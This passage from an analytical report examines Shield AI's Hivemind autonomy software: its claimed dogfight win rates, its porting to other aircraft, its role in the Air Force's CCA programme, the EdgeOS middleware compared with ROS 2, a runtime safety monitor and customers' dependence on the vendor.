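The figure can't come from the live flights, because there were too few of them. Even if each of the 21 flights up to September 2023 had included ten fights, and Shield AI's agent had flown and won all 210, the results would be compatible with a true win rate as low as 98.3% at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out a rate below 99.9% would take about 3,700 fights without a loss.

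The figure therefore almost certainly comes from simulation, where thousands of fights are easy to run. Hefron, too, said that the AI consistently beat human pilots in simulation. But the win rate depends heavily on the opponent. The practice opponents in the AlphaDogfight Trials ranged from "Zombie", which flew straight and level at a fixed speed, to an agent that had trained by fighting itself. Winning 99.9% of fights would be unremarkable against Zombie but extraordinary against the best human pilots with realistic sensors. Nothing that DARPA or the Air Force has disclosed shows a win rate that high against such pilots under those conditions.

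Tseng also told The War Zone that Shield AI carried out the first real-world autonomous F-16 dogfights in 2022. The timeline on Shield AI's product page, *Hivemind*, gives 2022 for the first AI-piloted F-16 and 2023 for the first AI dogfight. The dates probably differ because of whether a fight against a simulated opponent counts as a dogfight. If it doesn't, the correct year is 2023, which is also the year on DARPA's programme page (DARPA's *ACE*).

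In the same interview, Tseng said that Shield AI was the only company chosen to continue with the X-62A project. In its account of Kendall's flight, however, the company describes itself as "one of the companies" taking part (Shield AI). Tseng's claim may be true of a later phase.

### Moving to other jets

A company that sells software for many aircraft needs to adapt it to each one without much new work. Tseng's best evidence that Hivemind allows this is the Firejet, a small jet made by Kratos that normally serves as a target for air-defence crews. He said Hivemind was ready to fly it after 120 days of work, compared with three years for the F-16, and that 90% of Shield AI's work carries over from one aircraft to the next.

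The comparison probably makes the software look better than it should. Tseng did not say when the three years began, but the X-62A flights started in December 2022, a little over three years after the AlphaDogfight Trials began in September 2019. If he was counting from the start of the contest, most of that time went into inventing the agent, which the engineers would not have had to repeat for the Firejet. The F-16 also carried people, so the testers had to be much more careful about what the software might do. A fairer test would be how long Hivemind takes to reach a second crewed fighter, or how well it performs on the Firejet after 120 days.

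In 2025, Hivemind also flew the MQ-20 Avenger, a larger jet drone made by General Atomics. UAS Vision's *Shield AI Selected as Mission Autonomy Provider for the U.S. Air Force* repeats Shield AI's list of organisations with which it has demonstrated integrations, including General Atomics, Northrop Grumman and Airbus. An integration shows that the software can communicate with the aircraft and control it, but it is little evidence of how well the software fights.

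The US Navy's tests are more informative because the Navy published its own account. Hivemind first flew a BQM-177A, another target jet, in August 2025, and flew two together off California that December (Shield AI (2026)). A virtual F/A-18 fighter led the two jets and ordered them to defend patrol areas. According to NAVAIR (2026), the Navy's aviation command, they responded as ordered when simulated enemy aircraft moved towards those areas. Simulating the leader and the enemy is a sensible way to test teamwork safely, but the jets again didn't have to find an opponent with their own sensors.

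### Collaborative Combat Aircraft

Hivemind's largest opportunity is the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programme, which is meant to supply about 1,000 uncrewed jets that fly alongside crewed fighters. On 13 February 2026, Shield AI (2026) announced that the Air Force had selected Hivemind for the programme's technology maturation work, in which engineers try to remove technical risks before production. Two weeks later, the company announced the software's first flight on the YFQ-44A, a jet built by the defence company Anduril. Shield AI's *Hivemind Successfully Completes First CCA Flight Test Aboard Anduril’s YFQ-44A Aircraft* (2026) describes a flight over the Mojave Desert that tested integration rather than combat.

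A production contract followed in June. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* lists six contract holders that may supply the software: Anduril, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, RTX Collins Aerospace and Shield AI. Anduril, Collins and Shield AI also won funding for the first of two six-month competitive phases. The Air Force plans to choose a main supplier for the first batch of aircraft by summer 2027.

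Shield AI's most ambitious test so far took place on 26 October 2026. Stassis (2026), in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*, reports that Hivemind flew CCAs in a "multi-ship" formation for the first time and carried out beyond-visual-range tactics against aircraft. In such a fight, the opponents are too far apart to see each other and rely on radar and missiles. Deciding when to approach, fire and turn away, often on doubtful information, matters more than pointing the nose precisely, so Falco's skills would be of limited use.

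The size of the formation is uncertain. Comoglio (2026), in *Shield AI Hivemind Flies Multiple Air Force CCAs In Formation*, reports "several" aircraft and attributes the account to Shield AI. It is also unclear whether the opponents were real, but they were probably simulated. DARPA and the Navy both began with simulated opponents, and Shield AI would have had good reason to advertise the use of real ones, which would have been a much bigger achievement.

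The Air Force announced a different test from earlier that month, in which the pilot of an F-22 fighter took control of a YFQ-44A in flight (D'Urso (2026), in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*). This confirms that a fighter pilot can direct one of these aircraft from the air, but Shield AI is the only source for the formation flight and tactics of 26 October.

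Formation flying under jamming would be harder still. Without GPS, a jet's inertial navigation can drift by 0.8 nautical miles (1.5 km) or more an hour. If two jets' position estimates drifted in different directions, each jet's estimate of where the other was would soon be badly wrong, so they would need to measure the distance between them directly or share sensor data.

### How A-GRA works

Six companies can compete to supply software for the same jets because of the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), a set of interfaces that the government owns and every supplier has to follow. In simplified form, the mission software might send a message with a destination, speed and altitude. The aircraft's own flight software would then move the control surfaces to fly there and send back its position and remaining fuel. If every jet accepts the same messages, the Air Force can replace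 the mission software without rebuilding the jet.

A common interface saves more integration work as the number of products grows. Six software packages and two types of aircraft need up to twelve separate integrations without one, but only eight if each package and each type of aircraft is fitted to the standard once. With ten types of aircraft, the numbers are 60 and 16.

A shared interface doesn't guarantee equal performance on every aircraft. The ACE agents controlled the stick, rudder and throttle directly, so they learned how one particular jet responds and would need retraining for another. An agent that only issues headings and speeds is much easier to move between aircraft, because each aircraft's autopilot handles the differences, but it lacks the fine control with which Falco won its gunfights. The Air Force did not specify in its announcement how much direct control A-GRA gives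 an agent. For beyond-visual-range tactics, losing fine control probably matters little, which may be one reason a common standard is workable for CCAs.

Shield AI has a lot to gain from A-GRA. Anduril and General Atomics make the first two CCA types, and both also sell their own mission software. With private interfaces, they could have kept Hivemind off their aircraft or made it expensive to install. A-GRA requires them to keep their aircraft open to other companies' software.

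But the Air Force can buy licences from any of the six companies at any point over six years, and it pays the full licence fee only if the software meets its users' needs. If Collins or Anduril produces something better, the Air Force can remove Hivemind and keep the jets. Halldale's *Air Force Awards Contract for Autonomous Aircraft Software* repeats the company's view that the arrangement lets Hivemind spread across the whole CCA fleet. That is true, but the same applies to its rivals' software. Shield AI would have to keep outperforming them, and the Air Force would have the comparative results that outsiders lack.

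### X-BAT

Shield AI is also building its own combat jet, which would give Hivemind at least one aircraft that no other manufacturer could remove it from. The company unveiled the X-BAT in October 2025 as an autonomous fighter that takes off and lands vertically. In December 2025, Mathews wrote that the jet "will be flown" using Hivemind.

Shield AI's timeline lists the X-BAT under 2025 as the "first AI-piloted VTOL [vertical take-off and landing] fighter jet", directly after entries for things Hivemind had actually done. The company unveiled the aircraft that year. The timeline continues into 2026 with the CCA selection but has no entry for an X-BAT flight, so the aircraft had probably not flown when the company last updated the timeline.

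## Hivemind Enterprise and EdgeOS: the kits for outside developers

Brandon Tseng wanted Hivemind on far more than combat jets from the start. When he founded Shield AI in 2015, he decided that AI should power, command and manoeuvre every military asset by 2035. In *Betting on Autonomous Aircraft*, Tseng (2026) now expects autonomous systems to become ubiquitous in defence by 2040–2045 and blames slow procurement and reluctant investors for the delay.

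Tseng says Shield AI builds hardware only where it expects at least a tenfold improvement in performance for the price, and otherwise offers its software to other manufacturers. In an interview with Breaking Defense, he compared Hivemind to Android, which runs on phones from many makers. But he told The War Zone that installing Hivemind is harder than downloading an app, because engineers have to adapt some of its modules to each aircraft and its sensors. Selling the tools lets customers' engineers do that work, so the number of vehicles that can use Hivemind isn't limited by how many engineers Shield AI has.

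### From internal tools to a product

Shield AI first made the tools for its own use. According to its *From Concept to Combat* (2024), every company project, including the dogfighting work, started from the Hivemind software development kit (SDK). A Shield AI job advertisement from about the same time, *Principal Engineer, Hivemind Foundations*, describes EdgeOS as middleware for aircraft, boats and ground vehicles. In 2025, the company launched the whole set of existing tools as Hivemind Enterprise, though customers often still call it the SDK.

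Shield AI now sells Hivemind in two ways. Under Hivemind Solutions ("We build it"), its own engineers deliver a finished AI pilot for the customer's vehicle. Under Hivemind Enterprise ("You build it"), customers build their own. A Shield AI manager confirmed to Janes that the two are separate (Cushman, in *Shield AI acquires post-mission analysis tool to strengthen its autonomy systems*), so a successful flight under Solutions is little evidence of what an outside team can do with the Enterprise kit.

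Shield AI's *Hivemind Enterprise* lists four parts:

- **EdgeOS** runs on the vehicle and carries messages between the pieces of software.
- **Pilot** is a catalogue of ready-made functions such as state estimation, mapping, object tracking, route planning and teaming.
- **Forge** is the set of tools for designing, testing and analysing an AI pilot.
- **Commander** connects the vehicles to the command systems that operators already use.

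Suppose a coastguard wants a drone that looks for smugglers' boats. Its engineers could take state estimation and route planning from Pilot, write their own boat detector, and test them together in Forge. EdgeOS would then run the software on the drone, and Commander would show the detected boats on the operators' usual map.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, describes a trial of sending finished pilot software to a vehicle after testing. Developers package the software as a container, which bundles a program with everything it needs to run. The cloud service notifies the vehicle, which then downloads the container. This requires a network connection, so a drone that will fly under jamming has to get its update before it leaves.

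### How EdgeOS works

Many robotics developers use the Robot Operating System (ROS), a free collection of middleware and tools. Shield AI's *Hivemind EdgeOS* (2025) presents EdgeOS as a better choice for machines whose failure could kill people or cost a lot of money.

Developers build an EdgeOS program out of Blocks, each of which does one job. Blocks exchange messages through Ports, and each Port has a type that determines what it can carry. A camera Block might send images through an output Port to a state estimation Block, which uses them with inertial readings to produce a position. Developers could not connect the image output to an input for positions, because the types differ.

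A configuration file lists the Blocks and their connections before launch, whereas ROS lets programs create and remove connections while they run. If a programmer misspells the name of a connection in ROS, the route planner may start normally but never receive position messages. With a fixed list, a checking tool can find the unconnected input before takeoff. If something goes wrong, the file also gives investigators an exact record of what was running. A careful team can get much of this from ROS with start-up files and tests, but ROS doesn't require it.

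EdgeOS has its own language for defining messages, EOSLang. It allows optional fields, which can be left empty when a sensor can't measure everything. For example, a single camera may detect a vehicle without measuring its distance. If the message had to contain a distance, a programmer might fill in zero, and another Block could take that as a real measurement. EOSLang can also convert messages to ROS formats, so customers can keep their existing ROS software.

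EdgeOS can record the messages that pass between Blocks and replay them. If a drone loses track of a vehicle during a test, engineers can feed the same camera images to a corrected tracker and see whether it does better. Replay can't show how the drone would have flown with the new tracker. It might have turned differently, and its camera would then have recorded different images, so engineers need a simulator to test this.

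### Why copying matters, and how ROS 2 compares

EdgeOS passes messages by reference within a process (a running program with its own memory). The camera Block gives the next Block the image's memory address instead of a copy of the image.

For example, a colour camera with 1920 × 1080 pixels and three bytes per pixel produces 6.2 MB per image, or about 187 MB/s at 30 images a second. Fifteen such cameras, the number on Nova 2, would produce about 2.8 GB/s. If the detector, the tracker and the mapping software each made their own copy, the computer would have to copy 8.4 GB every second. Giving each program an image's address instead of a copy takes only eight bytes, whatever the size of the image.

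Shield AI compares EdgeOS with "ROS" without specifying a version. In the current version, ROS 2, components in the same process can also pass messages without copying them (Ishikawa-Aso and Kato, 2025, *ROS 2 Agnocast*). However, a crash in one component can bring down the others. EdgeOS blocks that share a process presumably carry the same risk. This matters more in a kit for outside developers, because a customer's new and lightly tested detector could crash the state estimation that the aircraft needs to navigate home.

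Developers can reduce the risk by running components in separate processes, but that makes copying harder to avoid. One solution is to put messages in memory that several processes can read. The established ROS 2 tools for this work mainly with fixed-size messages (*A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems*, 2025), but most standard ROS 2 messages vary in size. Ishikawa-Aso and Kato's Agnocast removes that limit by letting the receiving program read the sender's memory directly. When they tried it on one lidar connection in Autoware, an open-source self-driving system, the average response time fell from 64.5 to 54.5 milliseconds and the worst from 99.5 to 74.3. In *ipc_shared_ptr* (2026), Ishikawa-Aso, Yano and colleagues showed that the method still works well with 200 message channels running at once, about as many as Autoware uses.

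A ROS 2 team can therefore avoid most of the copying, but has to choose and set up the tools itself. Programs also often have to rearrange ROS messages into the layout their algorithms use, which takes time even if nothing else copies the data. Some EdgeOS programs could skip that step because EOSLang works directly with Eigen, a widely used mathematics library.

Shield AI writes that "published benchmarks" show EdgeOS handling millions of messages per second with delays below a millisecond. It does not name the benchmarks or give the message sizes, the hardware or a ROS 2 result. The figures are believable, since passing a memory address within one process usually takes less than a microsecond. But ROS 2 components that share a process also pass addresses, so the figures don't show that EdgeOS is faster than ROS 2.

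### Honeywell's six weeks

The best-documented outside project is by Honeywell Aerospace, which makes navigation systems and other aircraft equipment. Terrill (2026), in *Shield AI software cuts autonomous flight development to six weeks*, reports that Honeywell engineers began training on Hivemind in late April 2026 and flew a small multirotor autonomously by mid-June. In a demonstration in Minnesota on 8 July, the aircraft took off, followed a planned route, avoided a no-fly zone and returned.

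The second demonstration, near Phoenix on 8 October, was more demanding. Defence Leaders' *Honeywell and Shield AI Fly Two-Aircraft Autonomous ISR Mission Near Phoenix* (2026) describes a scout aircraft that found and tracked a target using its cameras and a detection model that Honeywell had trained. Hivemind sent the location to a second aircraft, which flew there and delivered a payload. This is good evidence that outside engineers can get their own software working with the kit. Neither account mentions jamming, so the demonstrations probably did not test the ability Shield AI is best known for.

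The companies say the first flight took six weeks instead of 54. The 54 weeks is an estimate of how long Honeywell would have needed from scratch, and engineers' estimates can be badly wrong in either direction.

It is also unclear what the 54 weeks would have produced. Free autopilot software can already fly a multirotor along a planned route, so a year seems far too long for that alone. If Honeywell's managers meant a full system capable of something like the October mission, the 54 weeks should be compared with the roughly 23 weeks from late April to 8 October. Hivemind would then still have saved a little over half the time.

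The first flight also used an easy aircraft, a multirotor, which can stop and hover while its software replans and costs little if it crashes. Honeywell plans to move on to larger uncrewed aircraft, where certification will be much more of the work. Hasson (2026) calls certification and trust the "central challenge" in mission autonomy in the July announcement of the partnership, *Honeywell Aerospace, Shield AI collaborate to advance development of autonomous aircraft*.

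### A monitor that can overrule the AI pilot

Nobody can test a complex AI pilot in every situation it might meet, so engineers add a much simpler program that checks the pilot's commands and overrides any that would endanger the flight. With this method, called runtime assurance, they need to prove only that the simpler program is reliable. *Resilient Shield* (Logan, 2025) describes a version that Shield AI has been developing since late 2024 with Level 5 Autonomy Labs, a company led by the former NASA engineer Mark Skoog. The program sits between Hivemind and the flight controls.

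Suppose a drone flies at 50 m/s towards a ridge 100 m above its current height and can climb at 5 m/s. It needs 20 seconds to clear the ridge and covers 1 km in that time, so the monitor has to take over at least 1 km away. If it takes over much earlier, it will interrupt safe flights.

The company and its partner flew three sets of tests in 2025:

| Month | Aircraft | What the monitor did |
|---|---|---|
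| June | Cessna 170 | Issued "Pull Up" alerts for simulated terrain |
| August | Remote-controlled Believer | Overrode Hivemind when it planned a route into simulated terrain |
| November | Bearhawk 5 | Handled four kinds of encounter with other aircraft, and one with traffic and terrain together |

The August test is the most relevant because it is the only one in which Logan mentions Hivemind's involvement. In the November test, the monitor located other aircraft from the positions they broadcast. Military aircraft often switch off these broadcasts in wartime, and Logan lists aircraft that don't cooperate as the next stage of the work.

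Jamming could also impair the monitor, which needs the aircraft's position to warn of a ridge. If it relies on the same position estimate as Hivemind and that estimate has drifted by 500 m, both programs will check the wrong piece of ground. Logan doesn't specify where the monitor gets the aircraft's position.

Shield AI intended to include the monitor in the SDK by mid-2026, but it is unclear whether it did. The Hivemind Enterprise product page doesn't list it. In its July announcement, Honeywell proposes to build the trusted layer from its own certified products and doesn't mention Shield AI's monitor.

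### Who uses the kit

Singapore appears to be the most advanced government user. Shield AI says in an announcement carried by ASDNews (2026) that Singapore's air force and defence technology agency have used the SDK to design, test and deploy their own mission autonomy, and that their feedback led to changes in the kit. The agency's chief executive, quoted in support, describes the purpose as building skills and does not name any aircraft in service with the software.

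In Japan, Mitsubishi Heavy Industries has reached flight tests. MilitaryLeak's *Shield AI and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries Ltd Complete Autonomous Flight Tests* (2026) reports that Mitsubishi's engineers went from testing the software alone to testing it on the aircraft's hardware in under two weeks.

Other projects are demonstrations. Tseng says Hivemind has flown Airbus helicopters. In September 2026, Hivemind ran two uncrewed boats off Portsmouth, both made by the British company Kraken. According to Seapower's *Shield AI and Kraken Technology Group demonstrate Hivemind-enabled autonomous maritime teaming* (2026), the boats searched an area, found a vessel, escorted it out and went back to searching.

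Some deals are at an earlier stage. In October 2026, the Italian company Leonardo agreed to use the SDK on Proteus, an uncrewed helicopter it developed with the Royal Navy (Felstead, *Leonardo selects Hivemind to further Proteus development*, 2026). The day before, Rheinmetall's joint venture in Qatar had signed a memorandum to explore using Hivemind on uncrewed boats, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Leonardo Bought the Autonomy, Not the Autopilot* (2026).

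None of these accounts describes a military unit using, on operations, an AI pilot that an outside developer built with the kit. The V-BAT and Nova are Shield AI's own aircraft, and its engineers probably did most of the work on the Ukrainian attack drones too. Shield AI's count of more than 40 "platforms" that Hivemind has piloted isn't evidence of such use, because a platform flown once in a test counts the same as one used regularly in a war.

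### Does 90% of the work carry over?

Tseng hasn't said whether his 90% counts lines of code, modules or hours of work. One of his examples is that "lessons from quadcopters improve V-BAT", but engineers can apply a lesson from one aircraft to another and still have to write new code.

The times that Shield AI and its partners report for different vehicles do get shorter:

| Vehicle | Reported time |
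|---|---|
| F-16 | 3 years |
| Firejet target jet | 120 days |
| Destinus Hornet drone | 2 months |
| Mitsubishi Heavy Industries aircraft | Under 60 days |
| Honeywell multirotor | 6 weeks |
| One-way attack drone | Under 2 weeks, with two engineers |

The Hornet figure comes from Chomsky, in *Shield AI and Destinus complete two-month integration of Hivemind autonomy*. If 90% of the F-16 work had carried over, the remaining tenth of its three years would be about 110 days. That is close to the Firejet's 120 days, but the match is weak evidence because the F-16 project was far from a routine integration. The later vehicles were also simpler (an attack drone, for example, doesn't have to land), which may explain part of the shorter times.

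Even if 90% of the code carries over, the saving in work could be much smaller. Suppose a project takes 100 weeks, 40 for writing software and 60 for testing it. Reusing 90% of the code saves 36 weeks, but if the engineers have to repeat all the tests on the new aircraft, the project still takes 64 weeks. Shield AI wrote in 2024 that autonomy projects fail in testing and validation, not for lack of ideas. Its simulation tools should shorten that stage, but the 90% figure doesn't show by how much.

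The figure is most plausible for the test tools, EdgeOS, and general planning software. It is less plausible for software tied closely to the aircraft and its surroundings, such as sensor software and agents that directly operate a jet's controls.

### What customers own

Shield AI tells Enterprise customers, "You build it, you own it." If Leonardo writes a program that searches for submarines, Leonardo will own it. Felstead writes that customers can also maintain and adapt their software independently.

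But the program would still need EdgeOS to run, and probably Pilot's functions as well. Honeywell saved time largely because it did not have to write those parts, which still belong to Shield AI. To leave Hivemind, a customer would have to replace them, rewrite the connections to its own software and repeat many of its flight tests. Leonardo could return to its own autonomy software, which Proteus used on its first flights, but a customer that started with Hivemind would have no earlier software to return to.

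The contract determines how much this dependence matters. Unlike a licence that expires, a permanent right to run EdgeOS, with access to its source code, would let a customer keep using the software if Shield AI raised its prices or changed owners. Nexithon Technologies notes that the price and length of Leonardo's licence are undisclosed, and that export rules could also affect what customers can do.

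That qualifies Tseng's statement that Singapore is on course to be the first country outside the United States with "true sovereign autonomy", which he defines as the ability to develop and field its own AI pilots. The kit may well provide that ability, but an American company would still control the underlying software, and the US government could restrict its export.

Aircraft manufacturers have another reason to be cautious, because Shield AI also sells aircraft. A company that builds its drone around Hivemind could end up bidding against Shield AI's V-BAT or X-BAT while relying on Shield AI for software updates.
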